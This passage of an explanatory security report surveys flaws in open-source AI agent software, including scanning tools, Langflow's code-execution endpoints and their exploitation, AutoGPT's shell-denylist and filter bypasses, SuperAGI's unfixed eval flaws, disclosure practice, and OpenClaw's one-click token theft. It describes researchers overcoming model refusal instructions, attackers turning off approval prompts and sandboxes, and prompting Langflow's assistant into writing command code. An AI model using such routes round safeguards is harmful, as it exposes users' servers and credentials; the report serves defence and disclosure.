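When Liu, Zhang and colleagues ran LLMSmith on the same agents, it reported 10 real flaws and 332 false ones, a false positive rate of 97%, compared with 13.7% in LLMSmith's own study. The team had an interest in a comparison that favoured their own tool, AgentFuzz, but the difference also has technical causes. Many agents check or restrict the values that reach a dangerous function, and LLMSmith can't detect these protections. It also missed 25 known flaws, 16 of them because they involved dangerous functions that were not on its list. The low error rate in LLMSmith's own study is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform on other kinds of software.

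AgentFuzz's figures also need caution. Its developers estimate that it finds 97% of flaws, but they calculated this from only 35 known flaws. They also checked 83 of the places that AgentFuzz had passed as safe and found one real flaw, in which the agent stored the attacker's text and ran it only during a later request. There were 828 such dangerous places in total, so AgentFuzz may have missed about ten flaws, although a single case is too little for a reliable estimate.

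The study also found that many developers tried to protect their agents by instructing the model to refuse dangerous requests, even where ordinary code could have checked the input. TaskWeaver, an agent maintained by Microsoft, had such an instruction. For 14 of the 34 flaws, the researchers had to overcome the model's resistance, and they succeeded every time. By contrast, an agent called BiSheng had a strict check that let only certain numbers reach a dangerous function, and that check held up. BiSheng had seven flaws elsewhere in its code.

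### Searching for variants of known flaws

Other tools have widened the search. *TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scanned 75 open-source projects with static analysis. Developers confirmed seven of the flaws it found and fixed five. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* looked for flaws that let a request use up an agent's computing resources, and found 36 in 16 of 20 agents. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) tests for flaws that involve several of an agent's tools. In November 2026, *AgentLens* reported 44 flaws in five widely used agent applications, after triggering each one in a running agent. This was 3.67 times as many as the older AgentFuzz detected, which implies that AgentFuzz found 12.

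These totals can't show whether agents are becoming more or less secure, because each tool looks for different flaws in different software. But the newer tools still find many serious flaws in popular projects, so the earlier searches did not find them all.

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, asked how often the same flaw turns up in different projects. They collected 688 projects that provide building blocks for AI systems and 251 flaws disclosed since January 2024. Similar mistakes recurred in projects that did similar jobs. For instance, seven projects let an attacker choose which web address the software would fetch, as in LangChain's APIChain. LlamaIndex alone had more than 17 variants of SQL injection in its components for different databases.

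This can happen even if developers haven't copied each other's code. The developers of two projects may both let users supply the address of a model to load, and forget that the file could contain malicious code. The programs can look quite different, so a search for matching code would miss the connection.

Dong and colleagues built InfraScope to find such cases. It starts from a published flaw and uses language-model agents to work out what made the attack possible. The agents then look for the same conditions in similar projects and, where they can, test their findings in a sandbox. In a trial with eight published flaws and 20 projects, InfraScope reported 31 candidates, of which 24 were real. The trial and a separate case study together uncovered over 20 previously unknown flaws. Developers had acknowledged 11 of them, and four had CVE numbers.

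InfraScope was more accurate than the two other tools in the trial, but it found only 35% of the flaws that at least one of the three detected. The coding agent Claude Code found 36%, but it produced many more false reports and used over seven times as much computing. Most of InfraScope's misses occurred because it stopped before examining the relevant files. When the researchers let it run longer on one project, it found the flaws it had missed, at about three times the cost. They used the open model DeepSeek-V3.2 and expect better models to improve the results.

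Several of InfraScope's seven false reports concerned software that was meant to run its user's code, such as a programming notebook. The agents correctly found that the code would run, but did not account for the person supplying it already being entitled to run it. LangChain's developers face the same question when they decide whether a report describes a flaw or expected behaviour. The answer often depends on who can reach the app, which the source code doesn't show.

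Dong and colleagues argue that maintainers should check their own projects whenever someone publishes a flaw in a similar one, before attackers automate the same search. Maintainers and attackers both have many published flaws to work from. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) collects 116 flaws in systems built on language models to test how well such models can repair them. *Agent Audit* (2026) presents a scanner that developers can run before they release an agent, and it still cites the 2023 flaws in LangChain's math chain and PALChain as reasons to run one.

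## Langflow: an endpoint reported in 2023 and attacked in 2025

One of the flaws that Liu and colleagues found in their scan was in Langflow, an open-source tool for building agents with little coding. The flaw was still there two years later, when criminals began to exploit it. Langflow users drag boxes onto a screen and connect them. A box might hold a language model, a prompt or a link to a company database. Langflow calls the connected boxes a flow.

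The program runs as a web server, and users can edit the Python code behind each box. *Unsafe at Any Speed* (Sunkavally, 2025), a report from the security company Horizon3.ai, describes this as "remote code execution as a feature" for anyone who can log in. Langflow was designed without a sandbox.

That is reasonable for a developer working alone on a laptop. But a Langflow server usually holds the credentials for whatever its flows use, such as AI services, cloud accounts and databases. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) notes that the people running it are usually developers, not security staff, and that many installations start as internal prototypes and later end up on the public internet.

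### Why checking code can run it

Langflow can check a user's code for errors before saving it. The check goes through an endpoint, an address on the server that accepts requests from browsers and other programs. Python can check code's syntax without running it, but Langflow also ran each function definition with exec, the same function that made LangChain's math chain dangerous.

Python evaluates some parts of a function definition immediately, and an attacker can put their own code in those parts. The developers may have considered executing definitions harmless because defining a function normally only makes it available for later use. Before version 1.3.0, the endpoint also did not require a login, so anyone who could reach the server could take it over with a single request.

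The attacker sends code directly to the endpoint, without needing a language model to write it, so even a model that resisted every prompt injection wouldn't prevent the attack. Bypassing the model also makes the attack more reliable than the ones on Auto-GPT and much easier to automate.

### One endpoint, several CVE numbers

Liu and colleagues tested Langflow 0.2.7 and listed the endpoint as CVE-2023-40977. They described the flaw in one line, as letting an attacker bypass the limits on when exec ran. In October 2024 they still gave its severity score as "Pending", and the CVE number apparently never became a public record, so a security scanner would have had nothing to look up. AKAOMA's *langflow CVE Vulnerabilities & Metrics* listed five Langflow CVEs in June 2025, the earliest from June 2024.

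Horizon3.ai's finding, CVE-2025-3248, concerns the same endpoint. Sunkavally traced the vulnerable code to Langflow's earliest versions, and OSV's *PYSEC-2025-36* (2025) lists every version before 1.3.0 as affected, including 0.2.7. A failed fix or a newly introduced bug is therefore unlikely, and the two identifiers most likely refer to the same defect, which had gone unfixed the whole time.

The public record doesn't settle the matter, because no advisory connects the two CVE numbers. MITRE's *Langflow < 1.3.0 Unauthenticated RCE via /api/v1/validate/code* (2025) links to the fix, the release notes, Horizon3.ai's report and one other advisory. Sunkavally discusses four earlier Langflow CVEs, all from 2024. Liu and colleagues' description is too short to show whether they exploited the same feature of Python or needed a login.

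At least one public warning came in between. GitLab's *CVE-2024-48061* (November 2024) cites issue 696 on Langflow's GitHub page, and according to Miggo, a test in that issue ran code through the same endpoint. The issue may have been Liu and colleagues' own report, but neither Miggo nor GitLab gives its author or date. In May 2026, GitLab still listed no solution.

Sunkavally thought the 2024 records looked "questionable" because the attacks seemed to require that the attacker could already log in or that the owner had turned logins off. Langflow's developers might also have dismissed them as expected behaviour. But if Miggo is right, at least one of the records involved an endpoint that strangers could use.

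### The attacks of 2025

Horizon3.ai spotted the suspicious endpoint within minutes of opening the source code. It reported the flaw privately through GitHub on 22 February 2025, and two days later posted a public issue asking the maintainers to look at the private report. It then contacted DataStax, one of the companies backing Langflow, through the disclosure platform HackerOne and by email. DataStax acknowledged the report on 26 February.

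The developers merged a fix on 5 March and released it in version 1.3.0 on 31 March. For almost four weeks, anyone could see the fix in the project's public code, but no release contained it. The CVE record appeared on 7 April, so users had a week to install the update before then.

The fix required a login to use the endpoint, but Langflow still ran the code it was checking. Sunkavally pointed out that an ordinary user could exploit this to become an administrator, although such users already had other ways to do that.

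On 9 April, Horizon3.ai released its own account, and someone else published working attack code the same day. At the time, Censys, a search engine for internet-connected devices, showed more than 500 Langflow servers exposed to the internet. Some may already have been updated, so fewer may have been vulnerable.

CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 5 May 2025. US federal agencies had until 26 May to deal with it, according to Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025). A researcher at the security company Qualys, quoted in SC Media's *Critical 9.8 Langflow RCE bug added to CISA vulnerability list*, said that attackers had installed cryptocurrency miners and reverse shells, which give an attacker remote control of a server. In June, Trend Micro described a campaign that used the flaw to spread Flodrix, malware that adds a server to a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.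 The attackers ran a small script on the Langflow server that downloaded and installed the malware, according to The Hacker News' *New Flodrix Botnet Variant* (2025).

CISA had listed no exploitation of the LangChain math chain or the two Auto-GPT escapes. Langflow was an easier target because attackers can find its servers by scanning the internet.

Attacks also continued long after version 1.3.0 fixed the 2025 flaw. Intruder's page collects posts from November 2026 about an attack from an internet address that Microsoft had linked to a campaign run with AI agents. The attacker tried the flaw on a decoy server and searched for keys to AI services. The fix had been available for 19 months by then, so the attacker presumably expected to find servers that nobody had updated.

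### The same endpoint again

In July 2025, Trend Micro's researchers reported two more flaws in the endpoint through the company's disclosure programme, the Zero Day Initiative. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Langflow exec_globals Inclusion of Functionality from Untrusted Control Sphere* (2026) describes one of them, CVE-2026-0770. The programme asked for an update in September and for the fix in October, then warned in December that it would publish the flaw. It published on 9 January 2026, when there was still no fix. Its timeline lists no reply from Langflow.

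The developers had added the login in version 1.3.0, but according to the advisory, the attack needed no login, and CIRCL's *CVE-2026-0770 (GCVE-0-2026-0770)* (2026) lists version 1.4.2 as affected. The most likely explanation is a setting that logs every visitor in automatically. BeyondMachines' *Critical Langflow RCE Vulnerability CVE-2026-33017 Exploited Within Hours* describes this setting as on by default, which would make the 2025 fix useless on any server whose owner had not changed the setting. But Sunkavally believed that most servers on the internet had logins turned on.

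Publishing an unfixed flaw was defensible after almost six months. The Zero Day Initiative could suggest only one protection, restricting access to Langflow, and owners could not do that for a flaw they had never heard of. Resecurity's *Exploiting Langflow's validate_code() Endpoint for Remote Code Execution* reports that attacks began on 27 June 2026 and that more than 220 attempts came from 64 addresses before CISA listed the flaw on 21 July. This time federal agencies had three days to respond, according to the CISA data reproduced by GCVE (2026). Arghire's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (2026) reports that by September attackers were also using the second flaw, CVE-2026-0768.

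The developers eventually removed the cause. Resecurity explains that version 1.10.1 checks whether code is correctly written without executing it, and that the developers added an automated test to catch the mistake if it returns. The fix came about three years after Liu and colleagues' finding, and could probably have come much earlier because the check never needed to run the code.

The sources disagree about when users could get this fix. AhnLab's *Langflow Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-0770)* reports that no patch existed on 27 July. Resecurity lists versions up to 1.7.3 as vulnerable and 1.10.1 onwards as fixed, but does not classify the versions in between. If the developers removed exec only in 1.10.1, those versions were vulnerable too. A scanner relying on the published range would then have missed them, as probably happened with LangChain's math chain.

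### Attacked within 20 hours

CVE-2026-33017 concerns a different endpoint, which lets visitors without an account run flows that Langflow's users have made public. According to the project's advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-VWMF-PQ79-VJVX* (2026), a visitor's request could include a replacement for the stored flow. The server then ran any Python code in the replacement without a sandbox. The developers had added a login to the earlier endpoint in 2025, but requiring one here would have defeated the endpoint's purpose.

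The advisory appeared on 17 March 2026 at 20:05 UTC. Within hours, the security company Sysdig set up honeypots, decoy servers that ran a vulnerable version of Langflow. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) dates the first attempted attack to 16:04 the next day, just under 20 hours after publication. Sysdig found no public attack code on GitHub at that point and concluded that the attackers had worked from the advisory, which named the endpoint and explained how an attacker could inject code.

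The first requests only tested whether the server would run a command. Four addresses sent the same request, so they probably belonged to one operator with an automated scanner. Other attackers then used their own scripts to search the decoys for passwords and configuration files. Just under 25 hours after publication, one of them copied the server's environment variables, the settings where Langflow installations typically keep their keys and database passwords. On at least one decoy, Langflow was running without administrator rights, but that can't protect keys that Langflow itself has to read.

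The servers Sysdig watched were its own decoys, although its headline refers to compromised "AI pipelines". It recorded attacks from six addresses in 48 hours, and two of those addresses shared a server for receiving stolen data. These observations show how fast attackers moved, but not how many organisations lost anything. The first real attack may have come before the first one Sysdig recorded, because the decoys were not yet running when the advisory appeared.

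CISA had not listed the flaw in its catalogue when Sysdig published its findings on 19 March, but Resecurity later named it among the Langflow flaws listed there. The listing confirms that attackers exploited the flaw. The 20-hour figure comes from Sysdig alone, and SC Media's *Critical Langflow RCE vulnerability exploited within 20 hours* (2026) repeats it.

Users had few options in those 20 hours. BeyondMachines told them to install 1.9.0.dev8, a development build, and CrowdSec dates the finished version 1.9.0 to 14 April, four weeks after the advisory. Anyone unwilling to run a development build in production had to block the endpoint or put another login in front of the whole server. The project should have had a regular release ready before it published such a detailed description.

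### How long users have to patch

The time between an advisory and the first known attack varied widely.

| Flaw | Advisory or CVE record | Release with the fix | First known attack | Time to attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | 7 April 2025 | 31 March 2025 | By 5 May 2025, when CISA listed it | 28 days at most |
| CVE-2026-0770 | 9 January 2026 | 1.10.1, according to Resecurity | 27 June 2026 | Over five months |
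| CVE-2026-33017 | 17 March 2026 | 14 April 2026, after a development build | 18 March 2026 | 20 hours |
| CVE-2026-33497 | 20 March 2026 | 1.7.1, before the advisory | 19 August 2026 | Five months |

Sysdig sees the 20 hours as part of a general trend. It cites the Zero Day Clock, a project that tracks more than 83,000 CVEs and reports that the median time from disclosure to attack fell from 771 days in 2018 to hours in 2024. The median time organisations take to install a patch is about 20 days. Sysdig sells software that detects attacks in progress, so it benefits if customers believe that patching is too slow.

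The time between disclosure and attack hasn't fallen steadily for Langflow. CVE-2026-33497 let a stranger read files on the server, and its advisory included a working example, yet CrowdSec saw no attacks for five months. CrowdSec's detection rule for the flaw had only been running since 3 August, so it could have missed earlier attacks. Still, users can't know which flaws attackers will try the day after disclosure, and a monthly update schedule would have been too slow for CVE-2026-33017 even if a finished release had existed.

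One of the files that CVE-2026-33497 exposed holds the key Langflow uses to sign its login tokens. Anyone who copied that key can log in as an administrator until the owner replaces it, even if the server has since been updated. In late August 2026, CrowdSec recorded a four-day burst of attempts to exploit the flaw, mostly from rented cloud servers. It suspects that the attackers were collecting keys for later use, but could not tell whether any of the attempts had succeeded.

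By then IBM was publishing formal security bulletins for Langflow. IBM (2026) issued one on 5 August and credited the researcher who had reported the flaws. This was a clear improvement on 2025, when Horizon3.ai had to try several channels to get an answer. But serious flaws keep appearing. Radical Notion's *Langflow Vulnerabilities* counts 185 CVEs since 2024, six of them in CISA's catalogue. Some of these must have been found because the attacks drew attention to the project.

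IBM's bulletin of 28 October covers four more vulnerabilities, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *Langflow*. Two have a severity score of 9.8 and can be exploited without an account. A third involves a language model, because a user with few privileges could get Langflow's built-in assistant to write and submit code containing system commands. All versions from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8 are affected, and the only remedy IBM offers is installing version 1.13.0.

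## AutoGPT after 2023 and the agent projects left without maintainers

AutoGPT's users, like Langflow's, have usually been able to install a version that fixes a published flaw. Significant Gravitas, AutoGPT's developer, raised $12 million in October 2023, kept developing the project and turned it into a hosted platform. SuperAGI, another open-source agent project from the boom, has nearly as many published flaws as AutoGPT, and some of the most serious still have no known fix.

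### The shell-command denylist

In 2023 Auto-GPT's developers did not fix one of the flaws that Positive Security had reported. Users could let the agent run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and restrict it with a denylist of forbidden commands or an allowlist of permitted ones, but a shell accepts the same command in so many forms that a check of its text will miss some. Limiting the agent to simple commands would have helped, but Positive Security noted that the agent needed complex ones to make full use of the shell. The researchers thought the lists might steer the agent away from certain commands, but warned users not to rely on them against an attacker.

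Shell command execution was off by default, which limited the number of people at risk. Users who turned it on while running Auto-GPT directly on their own computers were most at risk, because the program ran Python code in a clean container but ran shell commands without any sandbox.

The first CVE for the lists came almost a year later. MITRE's *Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in an OS Command in significant-gravitas/autogpt* (2024), published on 6 June, covers CVE-2024-1881, which let attackers get around both lists and has a severity score of 8.8. The developers changed the code, but someone soon found a way past the denylist in version 0.5.1. MITRE's *Shell Command Denylist Bypass in significant-gravitas/autogpt* (2024), published on 11 September, gives this second flaw, CVE-2024-6091, a score of 9.8. The two flaws are similar, and their scores differ by a full point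 only because the first was calculated for an attacker who already has some access and the second for one who has none.

The version ranges in these records are unreliable. MITRE lists the first flaw as affecting versions before 5.1.0, while INCIBE's *CVE-2024-1881* (2024), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, ends the range at 0.5.1, which is surely correct. AutoGPT has never reached version 5.1.0, so a scanner using MITRE's range would flag every copy. The mistake in the second record is more dangerous. Its description lists 0.5.1 as vulnerable, but its version field covers only earlier releases, so a scanner could pass the vulnerable version as safe. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-6091* (2024) correctly lists 0.5.1. DevGuard's *CVE-2024-1881* (2024), an entry in a scanner's database, lists no affected software for the first flaw.

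Two other AutoGPT flaws became public on the same day as the first denylist CVE. According to OSV's *CVE-2024-1879*, one let a malicious website send commands to an AutoGPT server on the local network of anyone who opened the page. The other, CVE-2024-1880, was in a component that read the agent's replies aloud on Macs. *New, old and new-old web vulnerabilities in the Era of LLMs* (Nastaj, 2024) explains that text meant for this component could run commands outside the folder to which the developers had confined the agent.

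### AutoGPT as a platform

The AutoGPT Platform runs on a server, where users build agents from ready-made components called blocks. Many people can share a server, and most of the platform's published flaws let one person harm the server or its other users. In 2023, by contrast, the main danger to someone running Auto-GPT was a stranger's web page.

The vulnerability list *Significant-Gravitas*, vuln.today's *Autogpt*, Tenable's *CVE-2026-33235* (2026) and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72922* (2026) together contain 30 AutoGPT CVEs published in 2025 and 2026. The last column below covers only flaws with a known fixed version.

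| Type of flaw | CVEs | Published | Known fixed versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overloading or crashing the server | 11 | February to mid-2026 | 0.6.32, 0.6.52, 0.6.63 |
| Request forgery | 7 | March 2025 to mid-2026 | 0.4.0, 0.4.2, 0.6.34, 0.6.52 |
| Access to other people's data, keys or sessions | 6 | April 2025 to mid-2026 | 0.6.51 |
| Running code or commands | 4 | March 2025 to February 2026 | 0.4.0, 0.6.44, 0.6.48 |
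| Running a script in another user's browser | 1 | Mid-2026 | 0.6.62 |
| Accepting outside messages without checking a secret | 1 | August 2026 | 0.6.70 |

The request forgeries resemble the trouble with the denylist. The platform's filter should stop agents from contacting a company's internal network, but attackers repeatedly found addresses that it did not recognise. CVELogic lists an early bypass that the developers fixed in version 0.4.0. Tenable's *CVE-2025-22603* describes another, fixed in 0.4.2, in which the filter ignored addresses in the newer IPv6 format. More than a year later, according to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-56663*, the filter still missed internal addresses that mixed the old and new formats, a flaw fixed in 0.6.52.

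Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-62615* (2026) records that, until version 0.6.34, the block for reading news feeds did not use the filter at all and fetched any address it received. The developers had made the same kind of mistake in June 2023, when their new Python command skipped the existing check on file names.

The developers also had trouble turning off a dangerous feature, evidently because disabling it left its code reachable. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists a flaw, published in January 2026, that let logged-in users run code through a block the developers had disabled. They fixed it in version 0.6.44. Two weeks later, NVD's *CVE-2026-26020* (2026) described a second route to the same block, which they closed in version 0.6.48.

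Many of the overload flaws take little skill to exploit. With two of them, sending about 10 kilobytes of text could make the server reserve roughly 50 gigabytes of memory and crash for all users. OSV's *CVE-2026-33232* describes another that let a visitor without an account fill the server's disk.

The advisories for the two memory flaws came out in mid-2026, although the fix was in version 0.6.32 and the developers had already reached 0.6.44 by January. Users who installed every update were protected long before the advisories appeared, but those who updated only for security reasons had no reason to install the fix for months. Other reports probably took just as long to become public. RedGem's *CVE-2025-32436* (2026) dates one overload flaw to 18 June 2026, but its number is from 2025, so the record was published at least five months after the number was reserved.

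The platform's version numbers overlap with those of the old command-line program. Version 0.4.2 of the program contained a sandbox escape in June 2023, and version 0.4.2 of the platform fixed a request forgery in March 2025. Anyone checking a copy of AutoGPT against a vulnerability record has to know which product the record covers.

Researchers now have a better way to report such flaws than the contact form and founder's email address that Positive Security used in 2023. The bug bounty site huntr handled the two denylist flaws in 2024. Since 2025 most AutoGPT records have come through GitHub's advisory system, which keeps the report, the discussion and the advisory in the same place as the code. GitHub also assigned the CVE number for the flaw published in August 2026.

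### Huntr and its deadlines

Huntr paid researchers who found flaws in open-source software and maintainers who fixed them. Huntr says it focused on AI software after the security company Protect AI bought it in August 2023.

Under huntr's *Participation Guidelines*, only the researcher, the maintainers and huntr's staff could read a report at first. Huntr invited the maintainers to confirm or reject the flaw, and if they did not answer, its staff decided within 45 days. The report was due for publication after 90 days, although maintainers could ask for more time. Huntr also reserved the right to issue a CVE against a maintainer's wishes if the flaw put many users at significant risk.

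These rules prevented maintainers from keeping a flaw secret indefinitely by not responding. They also mean that a CVE from huntr does not show that anyone on the project read the report.

### SuperAGI's unfixed flaws

SuperAGI is a program for building and running agents, and its developers publish it on GitHub as TransformerOptimus. The table combines the vulnerability list *TransformerOptimus* with Tenable's *CVE-2024-21552* (2024) and OSV's *CVE-2025-51472* (2025).

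| Published | Flaws | Severity scores |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July 2024 | SuperAGI runs the model's output as code | 9.8 |
| 20 March 2025 | Eight flaws reported through huntr, including code execution, exposed credentials and access to files | 6.5 to 9.8 |
| 19 June 2025 | An email attachment can reach files outside its folder | 5.5 |
| 22 July 2025 | An agent template can contain code that SuperAGI runs | 6.5 |
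| 19 and 20 April 2026 | Ten flaws, most of them missing checks on what a user may see or change | 5.4 to 7.3 |

The flaw from July 2024 was that SuperAGI passed the model's reply to Python's eval function, so anyone who could influence the reply could take over the server. The same flaw had become well known the year before through LangChain's math chain.

The most dangerous huntr report concerned agent templates, which store an agent's goals and instructions. MITRE's *Remote Code Execution in transformeroptimus/superagi* (2025) explains that SuperAGI passed parts of a template to eval without checking them. An attacker with an ordinary account could use this to run code on the server. MITRE scores the flaw, CVE-2024-9439, at 8.8, but the *TransformerOptimus* list shows 9.8. The other scores in that list therefore also need some caution.

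Huntr reserved the number on 2 October 2024 and published the record 169 days later, well beyond its usual 90 days. Huntr was probably publishing in batches, since all eight reports came out on the same day, as did four AutoGPT flaws, but SuperAGI's maintainers may have asked for more time. The record does not show whether they ever replied.

Two of the AutoGPT flaws published that day had already been fixed in version 0.4.0, but the SuperAGI record lists every version up to the "latest" as affected and links to no fix. PT Security's *PT-2025-12284* (2025) likewise identifies no newer version with a fix, and vuln.today's *Superagi* reports no patch for another of the eight.

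Researchers kept rediscovering the template flaw, which nobody had repaired. The CVE from July 2025 describes what appears to be the same mistake, with a much lower severity score. In March 2026 another researcher reported it to the VulDB database, which closed the report, *Submit #791071*, as a duplicate.

SuperAGI's development seems to have stopped at version 0.0.14. OSV lists that version as affected by the template flaw, and stack.watch's *Superagi Superagi* still lists it as the newest version affected by a flaw published in April 2026. The two other well-known projects ended in a more orderly way. Nakajima archived the original BabyAGI in 2024 and started a different experiment under the same name. Reworkd, the company behind the browser-based agent tool AgentGPT, turned to web scraping that year. An archive notice at least warns users not to expect repairs, but SuperAGI's users had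 to infer this from the lack of new releases.

The number of CVEs would not have helped users choose the safer program. In June 2026, Radical Notion's *significant-gravitas autogpt Vulnerabilities* listed 29 for AutoGPT, and its *transformeroptimus SuperAGI Vulnerabilities* listed 22 for SuperAGI. AutoGPT's list was longer partly because its developers were still confirming and repairing flaws.

### What a CVE without a fix means for users

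Updating does not protect SuperAGI users, because the newest version is vulnerable. They can repair the code, switch to another program or make the flaw harder to reach. The template attack requires an account, so limiting who can log in helps against it. But one of the flaws from April 2026 can be exploited without logging in, so the server should also be closed to outsiders. A sandbox can protect the rest of the computer, but not the keys that SuperAGI needs to work.

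Scanners handle this situation badly. The word "latest" in MITRE's record was clear enough in March 2025, but its meaning changes with every release, and scanners need a version number. OSV's *CVE-2024-9439* (2025) therefore lists only version 0.0.14 as affected, although the original record also covers all earlier versions, so someone with an older copy might get no warning.

An alert may also never reach the user. GCVE's *GHSA-mq78-p977-pwgv* (2025) shows that GitHub had not reviewed its own entry for the flaw, so the entry probably did not trigger GitHub's automatic warnings. If a scanner raises an alert, no update will clear it. A security team that sees the same alert every week may learn to ignore it, much as agents' users learn to ignore approval prompts. Or the team may set the scanner to show only flaws with a fix, which is sensible for a busy team with well-maintained software but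 hides the flaws in abandoned projects.

### Publishing when nobody answers

Coordinated disclosure, as GitHub describes it, depends on a maintainer who acknowledges the researcher's report. If the maintainer is absent, the researcher has to choose between publishing a flaw that users can't patch and keeping quiet about it.

OpenSSF follows a model policy that favours publishing the flaws it finds in other people's software. Maintainers have 21 days to respond. If they have shown no intention of fixing the flaw after 35 days, OpenSSF may publish everything. A maintainer who responds usually has 90 days before publication, but OpenSSF may publish the details immediately if the maintainer declines to fix the flaw. The limit is seven days if attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

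The policy's main justification is that it reduces harm to users. People can turn off a program or restrict access to it only if they know about the danger, and attackers may find the flaw on their own. This argument is particularly strong for an abandoned project, because waiting longer will not produce a fix. People deciding whether to install the program can also learn about the flaw from a public record, which might lead someone else to repair it.

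The case against publication is that it is certain to inform attackers but may not reach users. Attackers exploited one Langflow flaw less than a day after its advisory appeared, whereas a hobbyist who installed SuperAGI in 2023 probably does not read vulnerability databases. Radical Notion found public attack examples for 21 of SuperAGI's 22 CVEs. None of the 22 was in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, so there is no sign that publication led to widespread attacks, though some may have gone unreported.

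Maintainers may also have innocent reasons for not responding. OpenSSF's *Guidance for Security Researchers to Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures with Open Source Software Projects* notes that they are often volunteers who need more time than a company would. Ayala, Ngo and Garcia (2025), who studied maintainers' experiences with huntr, note that many have no security background. Maintainers may also miss a good report among many bad ones. The Apache Software Foundation, which supports many widely used open-source projects, stopped accepting reports through huntr because "the volume exploded and the quality imploded". Most reports it receives now involve a language model, but its *huntr.com discontinued* describes those from huntr as especially sloppy.

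These are good reasons to try several channels and to extend a deadline for a maintainer who answers, but weaker reasons to keep a flaw permanently secret in a program that people still run. Publishing a warning about SuperAGI was right, but the warning could have named the affected component and the available precautions without including a working attack. An attack example does little for users who can't install a fix, although it would help a volunteer write one.

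Huntr, which Palo Alto Networks acquired in July 2025, has since stopped making this decision for open-source projects. It closed its programme to new reports on 30 June 2026 and turned to hacking competitions, partly to spare maintainers the work of judging reports. It advised maintainers to move to alternatives such as GitHub's advisories, but abandoned projects have no one to do this. It also guaranteed access to old reports only until the end of August. The SuperAGI template record links only to its huntr report, so the details of this unfixed flaw may disappear.

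Huntr froze the remaining queue on 31 July and promised to keep every unprocessed report private. If one of those reports describes a flaw in an abandoned agent, the agent's users won't get a fix or a warning unless the researcher publishes the flaw elsewhere.

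## OpenClaw: the agent boom of 2026

In January 2026, with SuperAGI's flaws still unfixed, another open-source agent, OpenClaw, became popular almost as suddenly as Auto-GPT had. It is a personal assistant that runs on the user's computer and takes requests through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, started it as a weekend project in November 2025. Most early users knew it as Clawdbot, but Steinberger renamed it Moltbot on 27 January after a trademark complaint from Anthropic, and settled on OpenClaw three days later.

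According to OpenClaw's security programme, the agent can run shell commands and scheduled tasks, read and write files, fetch any web address, and send messages in the user's name. A typical Auto-GPT user gave that program an OpenAI key and a folder to work in, whereas OpenClaw's users also connected their private chats and online accounts. OX Security's *One Step Away From a Massive Data Breach* reports that OpenClaw stored passwords and keys unencrypted, and that deleted ones could remain in backup files. Ordinary malware on the same computer could collect these credentials without attacking OpenClaw.

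OpenClaw had 247,000 GitHub stars by 2 March. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) reports about 388,000 on 26 August and calls OpenClaw the fastest-growing project in the site's history. AutoGPT has gained roughly half as many stars since 2023. Steinberger recalls in a post for OpenClaw that he made every release himself at first. On 14 February he announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would take over the project. OpenAI gives the foundation money and technical help, according to SecurityWeek.

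### A link that handed over the agent

The best-known flaw, CVE-2026-25253, was in the web page where users manage OpenClaw. The page uses a secret token to log in to the gateway, the central program that links the model, the messaging apps and the agent's tools. Before version 2026.1.29, a link could make the page immediately connect to a different gateway and send it the token, so an attacker could steal the token if a user clicked a malicious link once.

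Most users had set up the gateway so that only their own computer could reach it. This did not protect them, because the attack went through the victim's browser, which ran on that computer. According to GitLab's copy of the advisory, an attacker with the token could change the agent's sandbox and tool settings and then run code on the machine.

depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026), the report by the security company that found the flaw, notes that OpenClaw then asked for approval before dangerous commands and could run them in a container. Neither would have stopped the attack, since anyone with the token could turn both off. Auto-GPT's first sandbox escape had a similar cause, a container that could rewrite its own start-up file.

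depthfirst's automated code analysis found how the token leaked, and one of its researchers combined this with a second flaw to take over the computer. Someone else had reported the same bug independently. The developers fixed it by making the page ask before it connects to a new gateway. That is another approval prompt, but users should see it so rarely that they are less likely to accept it out of habit.

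OpenClaw numbered its versions by date at the time, so the fix probably came out around 29 January, five days after the last vulnerable release. depthfirst says only that the developers responded quickly. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* dates the discovery to late January, which suggests that the repair took days, compared with two weeks for Auto-GPT's first escape. The public record also appeared faster than Auto-GPT's, for which users had waited two weeks. GCVE (2026) shows that MITRE reserved and published the CVE number within the same second on 1 February, the day depthfirst's report appeared.

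MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 8.8. In May, OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) still listed no available fix, although its description identified the fixed version. It also showed that the flaw was not in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. Updating did not help users whose tokens had already leaked, so depthfirst advised anyone who suspected a leak to replace their token.

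### Counting installations on the open internet

CyberInsider's *Critical 1-click RCE bug in OpenClaw enables full system takeover* reports that the number of OpenClaw instances rose from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in the last week of January. The figure presumably comes from an internet scan, because an outsider can't count copies that only accept connections from their own computer. If so, it greatly understates the number of users. It would also overstate the number of unprotected servers, since a scan also counts servers that require a password.

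Resecurity's *The Autonomous AI Butler That Could Expose Your Entire Digital Life* identified hundreds of installations on the public internet, many with weak logins or serious configuration mistakes. In several cases, an attacker could have read private chats, taken keys or run commands. This is stronger evidence of danger than the larger count, although it doesn't show what share of all exposed servers had these weaknesses.

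OpenClaw's *Security* explains that the gateway accepts only local connections by default, but that the project's container images accept outside ones, and it tells owners to add a login. As with Auto-GPT's Docker version, someone who chose a container for safety could be less safe in this respect. Some users also route connections to the gateway through another server, which could make a stranger's request look local. The gateway now rejects such requests if it has no login, according to OpenClaw's security guidance.

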